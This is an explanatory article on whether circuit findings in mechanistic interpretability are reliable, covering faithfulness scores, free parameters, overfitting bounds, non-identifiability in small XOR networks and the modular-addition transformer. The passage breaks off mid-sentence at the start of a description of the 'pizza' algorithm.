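# Do circuit findings in neural networks hold up? Scale of analysis, free parameters and the checks against overfitting

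## Circuits, scale and free parameters

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs its task well. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows, and a reader cannot simply look them up in the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. Its best-known product is the circuit, a small part of a network that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour.

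Showing that a proposed circuit fits a network's behaviour is easier than showing that the network actually uses it. A large network has thousands of parts, and there are far more ways to choose among them than inputs on which anyone tests the choice. A search with that much freedom can find a subset of parts that reproduces the behaviour on the test inputs, even though the network normally produces it in some other way.

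### Parts, edges and interventions

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This list is called the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately and consists of simple units called neurons. The heads and MLP blocks are the network's components. They read from the residual stream and add their output to it. Since nothing overwrites the stream, a head in the last layer can use the output of a head in the first layer. Researchers treat every such route from one component to another as an edge.

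*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the usual way of finding a circuit. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out and a metric that measures it. They choose which units to treat as the parts of the network. Then they repeatedly intervene on those units and discard every unit or connection whose removal barely changes the metric. The remaining subgraph of the network's computation is the circuit.

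One example concerns GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", it continues with a two-digit number above 17. The metric is the probability of the numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest. The comparison sentences have a start year ending in 01, which doesn't favour any particular ending for the second year.

Ablation replaces a part's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with an uninformative value, which can be zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input (resampling). Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. If a head receives its activation from the 1501 sentence while the rest of the network processes 1517, and the preference for numbers above 17 disappears, the head carried information about the start year. Conmy and colleagues favour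 values from real inputs because, they argue, zeros and averages push a network into states that no input would produce.

The standard summary of such tests is faithfulness, for which *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives the usual formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the metric for the intact network, m(C) the metric when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) the metric when every part under study is ablated. A circuit that does as well as the intact network scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated network scores 0. The following figures, invented for illustration, describe a network with four heads on the war-date task.

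| Heads left working | Metric | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| none | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A and B | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| C and D | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Heads A and B are sufficient, since they produce nearly the whole behaviour alone. They are minimal, because removing either from the pair makes the score collapse. But they are not necessary, because C and D still reach 0.90 when A and B are ablated. A researcher who began with C and D might have reported those two heads as the circuit instead. Researchers use the term non-identifiability for cases where several incompatible explanations pass the same tests equally well.

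In practice, faithfulness scores often fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies how models handle temporarily ambiguous sentences, one circuit scored 3.48, meaning its metric was more than three times that of the full model. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts of the network that work against the behaviour. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how a model learns labels from examples in its prompt, reports that a set of 189 heads did better than the intact model because it excluded late heads that, on balance, hindered the task. A score above 1 therefore indicates that the circuit and the network behave differently, even if the circuit does the task well.

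### Three senses of scale

When people call a circuit small or ask whether a finding scales, they may mean how fine-grained the description is, how large the circuit is relative to the network, or how wide a range of inputs the claim covers.

Grain is the size of the unit of analysis. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, so an analyst who works with components chooses among 156 units. The network also has about 32,000 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of the graph, and nearly 37,000 neurons in its MLP blocks. An analyst can split all of these further by token position. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains that no unit is the obvious choice, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts and a single concept may spread over many neurons. The field also has no accepted method for deciding which of a large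 model's millions of neurons to study.

Circuit results depend on the level of detail used in the test as well as in the search. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select, even when the search selected only a few of those connections. The components can then use connections outside the stated circuit, which inflates the result. Keeping only the selected connections is a stricter test.

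A circuit's size is a proportion, so it depends on what is counted in the total. On the war-date task, the search by Conmy and colleagues kept 68 edges, about 0.2% of the total. Other small counts leave out components that the analysts included automatically. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close brackets, reports that a single head in GPT-2 Small, taken at one token position, gives a faithfulness of 0.96 when there is one bracket to close. That circuit also includes all the network's feed-forward (MLP) blocks, so "one head" means one head out of those that the search was allowed to drop. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* counts everything in the first three layers of Gemma 2 as part of the circuit, whether or not it passed the threshold.

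The bracket study also shows that the number of heads needed depends heavily on the range of inputs. With three brackets to close instead of one, GPT-2 Small needs 1,264 position-specific heads to reach 0.90. The number does not always rise with the number of brackets, however. CodeLlama-7b, a larger model trained on program code, needs 31 heads for one bracket, 23 for two, 5 for three and 152 for four. A statement such as "this model closes brackets with one head" can be true of one subtask but greatly understate the number of heads needed for a similar one.

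Most language-model circuits are deliberately studied on a narrow range of inputs. Researchers have worked out what some very small networks do on all of their training inputs, but Conmy and colleagues consider that out of reach for language models, so circuit studies take one task at a time. Even a single task has variants, so *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests each circuit both on the variant it was found on and on others. With 5% of the edges, circuits from one search method had a median faithfulness of 0.90 on their own variant, but a claim about the whole task also needs the results on other variants. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that good average faithfulness can hide failures on individual prompts, and that circuits generalise poorly to adversarially chosen prompts.

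### Choosing parts as a form of fitting

Searching for a circuit means choosing which parts of a network to keep, without changing any weights. Engineers use the same operation to teach networks new tasks, so a circuit search may do more than observe the network. In *Piggyback* (2018), a single network with frozen weights learns several new tasks, and most of what changes between tasks is a mask that marks each weight as on or off. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) uses masks instead of further weight training to adapt language models. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) reports that masks that switch off half the weights of BERT, an early Google language model, yield subnetworks that perform competitively with a BERT whose weights were fully trained on the task.

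Circuit research borrowed a tool from this line of work. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) uses gradient descent, the ordinary training algorithm of neural networks, to find a mask under which a model does a given linguistic task. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to search for circuits by changing its objective so that the masked network had to match the original network's predictions. The new objective helps because it ties the search to what the network already does, but it does not remove the mask's capacity to fit, which depends on how finely the mask divides the network. A mask over BERT's weights involves on the order of a hundred million on-off choices, while a mask over the attention heads of GPT-2 Small involves only 144.

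An analyst chooses which parts of the network to keep, the metric, the kind of ablation, the comparison prompts and the threshold below which an effect counts as negligible. All of these choices are free parameters, and they can affect the result substantially. Conmy and colleagues found that search methods were very sensitive to the choice of comparison prompts.

Physicists have long warned against trusting a fit that relies on too many free parameters. In the essay *A meeting with Enrico Fermi*, Dyson (2004) recalls visiting Fermi in the spring of 1953 with calculations of how mesons scatter off protons, which agreed well with Fermi's own measurements. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculations used, and Dyson said four. Fermi then quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and added that a fifth would make the trunk move. Although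 the agreement with the data was genuine, the theory behind the calculations turned out to be inadequate, because mesons and protons consist of quarks, which nobody had yet proposed.

### How many prompts a search needs

Statistical learning theory quantifies how much this freedom raises the risk of overfitting. Suppose that each circuit receives a score between 0 and 1 on each prompt, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the prompts are independent draws from one source. For a single circuit fixed in advance, the probability that its average score over n prompts differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²) (Hoeffding's inequality).

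The inequality does not apply to the winner of a search. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, a set of lecture notes, gives the reason: the choice of winner depends on every prompt in the sample, so its scores on those prompts are no longer independent of one another. The remedy is to demand that all K candidates be measured well at once. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most K times the chance for one. Simovici, in *Learning via Uniform Convergence*, sets this total equal to a tolerated error probability δ and solves for the number of prompts:

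n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

The table gives the number of prompts needed for a margin of ε = 0.05 and an error probability of δ = 0.05. The last column uses the same formula to give the margin that 100 prompts can guarantee. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used 100 prompts for each run in its comparison of four search methods.

| What the search may choose | Candidates K | Prompts for a margin of 0.05 | Margin with 100 prompts |
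|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one circuit fixed in advance | 1 | about 740 | 0.14 |
| Any subset of 14 heads | 16,384 | about 2,700 | 0.26 |
| Any 68 of 32,000 edges | about 10^210 | about 97,000 | none (above 1) |
| Any subset of 32,000 edges | 2^32,000 | about 4.4 million | none (above 1) |

The search over 14 heads is an illustration. The third row has the dimensions of the war-date search in GPT-2 Small, but the 68 edges in that circuit were not a target set in advance. ACDC, the program that Conmy and colleagues wrote for the search, removes an edge whenever doing so worsens the result by less than a set threshold, and 68 edges remained. The fourth row, which puts no limit on size, is therefore arguably the fairer count. Because K enters through its logarithm, each further part that a search may keep or drop adds only about 139 prompts to the number required. The total becomes prohibitive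 only because a fine-grained search has tens of thousands of such parts.

These are worst-case guarantees, and a search that doesn't meet them may still have found the right circuit. The calculation treats two circuits that differ in a single edge as unrelated candidates, although their scores will be nearly the same. Sutherland calculates that a similar bound would require about 28 billion examples to train a 100-megabyte image classifier to within 20 percentage points of the best it could do, though engineers train such classifiers successfully on far fewer. In the war-date case, researchers working by hand had already identified all 68 edges. The bound also applies only to bounded scores, and neither faithfulness nor the divergence measure that guides ACDC has an upper limit.

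A held-out test gives a guarantee with far fewer prompts. Researchers settle on a circuit, then score it on new prompts that played no part in the search. K is then 1 again, and about 740 prompts are enough, however the circuit was found. The same prompts can't be reused for this test if the researchers adjust the circuit after seeing the result, because those prompts have become part of the search. The guarantee also covers only the kind of prompt in the sample, so testing on new sentences from the old template doesn't show whether the circuit works on other templates.

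A circuit's score can hold up on held-out data and still measure the wrong thing. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared circuits of equal size from the same search method and found that the one with better faithfulness sometimes did the task worse on new prompts. In one group of pairs where this happened, choosing the circuit with better faithfulness would have reduced held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

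### Six heads in a jet tagger

A score that holds up on new data still doesn't show that the chosen parts do better than others would. The natural check is to compare them with parts picked at random. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this on a network small enough that the result is easy to interpret. Their transformer classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions at machines such as the Large Hadron Collider. Its task is to separate jets that began with a top quark from ordinary ones. They measure success by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random top-quark jet above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full network reaches 0.979.

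Rai and Ganguly set the output of each of 16 attention heads to zero in turn, ranked the heads by how much performance fell, and took the top six as their candidate circuit. Twelve of the 16 had statistically significant effects, so the cutoff of six was a choice. With the other ten heads switched off, the six score 0.953, which they report as 97.3% of full performance. That figure drops to about 94% if performance is measured from the guessing level of 0.5 instead of from zero. One head by itself scores 0.868.

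Rai and Ganguly then drew 200 random sets of six heads. The average score was 0.869, with a wide spread, and 8 of the 200 sets (4%) did at least as well as the chosen circuit. There are 8,008 ways to pick six heads from 16. If 4% of them do at least as well, that makes about 320 sets, though the sample is small and the true number probably lies between 140 and 620. They say that their circuit is better than most sets of its size but not unique, and that testing every set would settle its rank. This would take about 40 times as many evaluations as they ran.

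Overfitting to the sample is a minor worry here. The heads were chosen and scored on the same test data, and a held-out test would have been cleaner. But with 8,008 candidate sets and 50,000 jets, the formula above gives a margin of about 0.011 for a score such as accuracy. AUC is not a simple average over jets, but its margin is unlikely to be much larger. The score of 0.953 is almost certainly a real property of those six heads. Several hundred other sets probably share it, so the score alone cannot identify the six as the network's mechanism for finding top quarks.

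The case for these particular heads therefore rests on the other evidence, which has weak points. Rai and Ganguly assign the heads roles as sources, relays and a readout, partly on the basis of activation patching. The clean and corrupted runs differed by only 0.068 on the network's log-odds scale, so the leading head's effect of 4.25 is a multiple of a very small quantity, although the signs of the effects held under a second kind of corruption. The same six heads also ranked highest in all five training runs. But head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, and independent runs would be expected to give the same job to differently numbered heads, so this agreement needs explaining. Rai and Ganguly also report that switching off two heads in the same layer does less damage than the sum of their separate losses, which they take as evidence that some heads duplicate each other. In all four such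 pairs, the joint damage equals that of the weaker head alone to within about 0.001. Real redundancy could conceivably produce that pattern, but so could a coding error in which one mask overwrites the other.

The range of inputs also matters here. When Rai and Ganguly sorted jets into three bands by mass, the circuit scored between 0.850 and 0.870 in each band, while the full network scored between 0.921 and 0.950. Counting only performance above chance, the circuit recovered 80 to 83% of the full network's performance within the bands, compared with 94% for all jets together. This is probably because top-quark jets tend to be heavier, so a circuit that does little more than measure jet mass will score well on the mixed sample.

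Comparison with random sets of heads has revealed a larger gap in a language model circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tested the 67 heads it had named and assigned roles, alongside only the late MLP blocks. These heads did no better than 67 random heads or no heads at all. Further screening added twelve heads, and the resulting set of 79 kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right label, while a random set of similar size kept almost none. The extended circuit passes a test that the original failed, but the extra search also gave more chances to overfit.

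## A network that computes XOR

Rai and Ganguly tested only a sample of the possible sets of six heads. In a small enough network, researchers can test every candidate. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks trained on logic gates, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. Their main example learns XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is a multi-layer perceptron with two hidden layers of three units each. Its 18 connections can be kept or dropped in 262,144 ways, few enough for a computer to test them all.

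XOR has only four possible inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a circuit gets all four right, its score can't be due to a lucky sample of inputs. If several incompatible explanations still fit perfectly, the problem is non-identifiability rather than a shortage of test data.

### Two strategies and four searches

Researchers look for mechanisms in two ways. Some find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". Others propose an algorithm and then look for the units that carry out its steps ("what-then-where"). Each strategy involves two searches, and either could return more than one answer.

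The circuit-first strategy begins by searching for subsets of the network that give the right output on all four inputs when everything else is ablated. It then searches for ways to assign a logic gate to each unit in such a circuit. Because activations are continuous, the analyst must also define which activations count as 0 and which as 1. A reading is perfect if every unit's value, coded this way, matches its gate's output on all four inputs.

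The algorithm-first strategy starts from a set of gates that computes XOR and a mapping that assigns each intermediate value to a group of units. An interchange intervention tests the mapping by giving a group of units the activation it has on another input. The mapping is perfect if the network's output after every such intervention matches the algorithm's prediction. One search finds the algorithms that have a perfect mapping, and the other counts the places in the network that fit a given algorithm. In larger networks, researchers can't list every mapping, so they usually fit mappings by training.

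| Strategy | What the search lists | Perfect results |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits | 85 |
| Circuit first | Logic-gate readings of each circuit | 535.8 on average |
| Algorithm first | Minimal mappings for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

The circuits and their readings together make about 45,500 perfect explanations of a network with six hidden units.

### How different gates produce the same output

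XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways. One method computes A OR B, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and A NAND B, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1. It then outputs 1 if both results are 1. Another method checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either holds.

| A | B | A OR B | A NAND B | Output: both | A, not B | B, not A | Output: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
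| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical, so no test of outputs alone can tell the methods apart. The intermediate columns differ, so an interchange intervention can, at least once the analyst has fixed which units stand for which step. Suppose the input is 11 and the analyst gives the second intermediate step the value it has on 00. In the OR/NAND method, that step changes from 0 to 1 and the output becomes 1. In the other method, the step is 0 on both inputs, so the output stays at 0.

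A single circuit can also be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, P and Q. P is active on every input except 00, and Q is active only on 11. The output unit is active when P is active and Q is not. If "active" stands for 1, then P is an OR gate, Q is an AND gate and the output gate computes "P but not Q". But Q is never active while P is inactive, so the output for that case is undetermined. The output gate could equally be an XOR gate, which would make the explanation of XOR circular.

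The analyst can also treat "inactive" as 1 in either unit, which turns OR into NOR or AND into NAND and changes the output gate to match. With two codes for P, two for Q and two possible output gates, one small layer has eight readings. More layers multiply that number, which helps explain the average of several hundred readings per circuit.

### Spare capacity

The number of explanations rises steeply with the width of the network. With two units in each hidden layer, the median was 38 explanations for the circuit-first strategy and 8 for the algorithm-first strategy. With five units in each layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700.

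Some of this growth occurs because a wider network has more subsets to test and more units to label. But the number of explanations fell, though not to one, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more gates at once, up to four. This suggests that the number depends on the network's capacity relative to the task. A network with more units than it needs can compute the same thing in several places, or contain units that an analyst can include or leave out without making a difference. It has fewer spare units when it must use the same ones to compute several gates. A larger set of gates may also be a stricter test, because an explanation has to match more behaviour.

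*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports a compatible pattern in other small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, and simplifying the task left a single causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, were only weakly associated with unique explanations, so making a network sparser does not reliably make its explanation unique, at least in networks this small.

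It is unclear what these trends imply for language models, which are far larger but also do far more than compute four gates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that non-identifiability persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were less common when a model was confident of its answer.

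### What the counts include

The totals run into the thousands, but they overstate the number of rival theories. A circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as new, although nobody would call it a different mechanism. Reversing a unit's code renames the gates but changes nothing in the network. The counts also depend on how closely a circuit has to match. If an output above some cutoff counts as 1, two circuits can agree on all four answers while their raw outputs differ considerably.

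Other limits make the counts too low. The counts include only explanations in terms of logic gates, and a trained network may well compute XOR in a way that has no natural description in those terms.

Redundant counting does not explain the whole result. A replication with two hidden layers of two units each also found several perfect circuits, many of which were not contained in one another. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the problem is unlikely to be peculiar to XOR. The MNIST evidence is weaker than the XOR result in one respect, because nobody can test a circuit on every possible image.

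### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may be good enough if people can use it to predict and change what a network does. An engineer who wants to correct a fault needs to know which parts to alter, and might not care that a different description would also have worked.

An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which Méloux co-wrote, helps test this reply. Two units, A and B, each copy a single input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If an analyst ablates one unit by setting it to 0, the other still gives the right output. Each unit is therefore a perfect circuit, as is the pair. The table shows the output when the analyst forces A to a particular value.

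| Intervention | Full network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 1, A forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An engineer who believed that A was the whole mechanism would wrongly expect switching it off to stop the output. Only the circuit with both units predicts the network correctly in both rows, and the same holds by symmetry for interventions on B. Requiring explanations to support prediction and control therefore rules out those that match the network only when nobody interferes with it. A unique explanation is unnecessary only if the remaining explanations agree about the effects of every change that someone might want to make.

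Papers disagree about whether alternative circuits are interchangeable in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes circuits with different structures that are functionally interchangeable, in which case it would matter little which one a researcher reported. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own set of alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Its concern is with explanations that companies file with regulators, which present one account as the reason for a model's behaviour even though another analyst could have made equally defensible choices and reached a different one. This is a more serious problem for someone who has to rely on the filing than for a researcher comparing methods.

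Having several interpretations of one network is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction and so need not be unique. Every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and coarser descriptions of the same circuit can also be correct. For example, "it computes XOR" and "it combines OR with NAND" can both be true of one network. The case for requiring uniqueness is strongest when interpretations at the same level disagree about what the intermediate steps carry, as the OR/NAND method and the "one but not the other" method do.

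### Choosing the smallest circuit

Researchers generally prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but breaking ties by size fails in the example with two copies. A and B are equally small and both give a false prediction, while the larger circuit predicts the interventions correctly.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish several meanings of "minimal" with another toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

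- one part outputs x₂
- two parts output x₁
- two parts output x₁ XOR x₂
- one part outputs x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The network takes the XOR of all six outputs. The duplicates cancel, so the final output is x₂. The part that outputs x₂ and the two that output x₁ make a faithful circuit. Removing any one of the three breaks it, so it passes the usual test of minimality. But removing both x₁ parts leaves the x₂ part, which still gives the network's output by itself. A stronger definition of minimality requires that removing any group of parts breaks the circuit, and the strongest requires that the network contains no smaller faithful circuit.

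This network has six parts, so its 64 subsets can be counted by hand. Sixteen of them always output x₂. Five of these satisfy the stronger definition: the x₂ part alone, and four pairs that each combine one x₁ part with one x₁ XOR x₂ part. Only the x₂ part alone satisfies the strongest definition, so the smallest circuit is unique here. But it still describes the intact network's behavior poorly, because flipping the output of any of the six parts would flip the answer.

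Finding a circuit that meets the stronger definition is also difficult. The standard method starts with the whole network and removes parts one by one as long as the circuit remains faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this works if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network violates that condition, because adding one x₁ part to the x₂ part makes the output wrong. The circuits that outperformed the intact model indicate that language models can violate it too.

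### Adding causal tests

A natural response to the example with two copies is to require that a circuit also respond to interventions as the network does. The 2026 blog series "Which Circuit is it?" tried several such tests in turn on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two units each. It first compared the perfect circuits on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range, such as 10 in place of 1. These tests did not settle which of the two leading candidates was better. In a version of the network trained with almost no noise, the tests gave conflicting results, with one circuit more robust to noise and another better on unusual inputs.

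Intervening on units inside the circuits slightly favored one candidate. If the circuits were complete explanations, intervening on units outside them should have made no difference. Setting those outside units to values in the normal range made little difference, but extreme values made every candidate fail. These failures are hard to interpret because a network may never reach such values on its own.

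The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, takes activations from runs on two different inputs, one "clean" and one "corrupted", and combines the circuit from one run with the rest of the network from the other. It scores four properties:

- **Sufficiency:** putting the clean circuit into the corrupted run restores the original output.
- **Necessity:** putting the corrupted circuit into the clean run destroys it.
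- **Completeness:** putting the clean surroundings into the corrupted run does not restore the output.
- **Independence:** putting the corrupted surroundings into the clean run does not destroy it.

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Completeness and independence distinguished one set of units from the others, the same set that had ranked slightly ahead before. The useful evidence came from altering the rest of the network, which isn't done when a circuit is tested in isolation.

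However, several versions of this set of units keep different connections, and the leading versions all had the same scores. Some of them are not contained in one another, so they can't all be the same smaller circuit with extra connections added. In this single network with four hidden units, the extra criteria identified the units but not the connections. In the example with two copies, by contrast, interventions on single units are enough to leave only one circuit. How much stricter causal tests reduce the number of explanations depends on the network and on how detailed the claim is.

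### Proofs over continuous regions of input

For XOR, four tests cover every intended input. An image classifier accepts inputs that vary continuously, so a circuit can match the network on each tested image and fail on one that is almost identical. Hadad and colleagues address this with neural network verification, a set of methods for proving that a network satisfies some condition throughout a region of inputs. They call a circuit input-robust if

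‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f_G(z) is the output of the full network on input z, f_C(z) is the output of the circuit with the rest of the network fixed at chosen values, and δ is the largest difference allowed. Z consists of a small region around each sample input. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into a larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

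They ran the same removal procedure with two checks, one on sampled inputs and one using proofs, and got one circuit from each of 100 batches per dataset. The removable parts were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other datasets. Every circuit found with proofs was robust by construction. The table shows how often the circuits found by sampling were robust.

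| Dataset | Robust circuits, sampling | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the circuits found by sampling failed on inputs close to the ones they had passed on. Robust circuits were only slightly larger, but finding them took minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification methods are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

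The same approach can cover the values that replace the ablated parts. Circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to their average were robust in only 33 to 63% of cases when the replacements could be any values the network produces for a region of inputs. Requiring this robustness also affects non-identifiability. In the example with two copies, the circuit with A alone works if B is set to 0 but fails if B may take the value it has on another input, because setting B to 1 forces the output to 1 even when X is 0. The stricter test therefore rejects A alone and B alone and keeps the pair.

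Under certain technical conditions, requiring agreement over both regions together also guarantees that adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit. The removal procedure then always ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed without making it unfaithful. In some runs, Hadad and colleagues also showed that no smaller circuit existed, because the circuit's size matched a lower bound they had computed.

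Even a proof of this kind can leave several circuits of the same size. Suppose that three units each copy the input and the output follows the majority. Any two of them determine the output whatever the third does, so all three pairs pass the test.

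## A small transformer trained on modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a transformer that is still small enough to run on every possible input. Unlike the XOR network, it has too many possible circuits to test them all, since there are 2^512 ways to keep or drop the neurons in its MLP block alone. The paper's explanation of how the transformer works therefore needed other kinds of evidence. The task has since become a standard test case, and several groups have checked that explanation or replaced parts of it.

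The network learns modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113 and a transformer with one layer and four attention heads. The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and became accurate on the rest only after about 10,000 passes through them. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

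### Addition by rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns addition into rotation around a circle, and it does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, moving from one number to the next is a turn of w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, places a and b on the circle by storing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
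2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, as in the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each candidate answer c, using cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies.

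The result of step 3 is 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns.

For 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the number 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°, not counting whole turns. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of 0.786 and a sine of 0.619, which is the point at 38.2°. The number 17 sits at the same point, and it is the correct answer because 50 + 80 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17.

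A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong answers. The table shows the scores for four candidates, first with frequency 14 and then with all five frequencies that the network uses (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The five have equal weight in these scores, although the trained network weights them somewhat differently.

| Candidate answer to 50 + 80 | Frequency 14 | All five frequencies |
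|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so the five frequencies together leave a comfortable margin.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

The first evidence came from a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network use five of those six. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

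The activations also fit the explanation. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activity along the ten directions in which the output weights read them, and the predicted cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98% of the variance along each. Five fitted coefficients, one per frequency, explain 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. Even counting the choice of five frequencies from 56, which allows about 3.8 million combinations, the explanation has very little freedom compared with the data it fits.

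The ablations test whether the network depends on these waves. They measure loss, the error that training reduces.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten predicted directions | 5.27 |

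Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network does no better than chance without the ten directions. Keeping only the predicted parts gives a lower loss than the intact network. This is less of a warning sign than a faithfulness above 1 in a language model, because all the losses except the last are so close to zero that the difference hardly matters.

The explanation also helped to describe how the network learned, although it was built to describe only the trained network. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five final frequencies. This measure began to improve well before accuracy on new pairs jumped, which suggests that the circuit forms gradually while memorisation still masks its effect. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, followed a simpler network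 on the same task and found that its frequencies settled only near the end of training, some time after the jump. An analyst who studies a network as soon as it becomes accurate may therefore find frequencies that the network later drops.

Most of this evidence concerns which frequencies the network uses. It is weaker evidence of how the network combines two angles into one in step 2, because a different method could use the same frequencies.

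### The midpoint of two numbers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described such an alternative in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the rotation algorithm the clock. It needs products of the two inputs, which attention can supply. They trained transformers with p = 59, including a version with constant attention, which always gives both numbers equal weight and so can only add their embeddings before the MLP block.

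The second algorithm, the pizza, works with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

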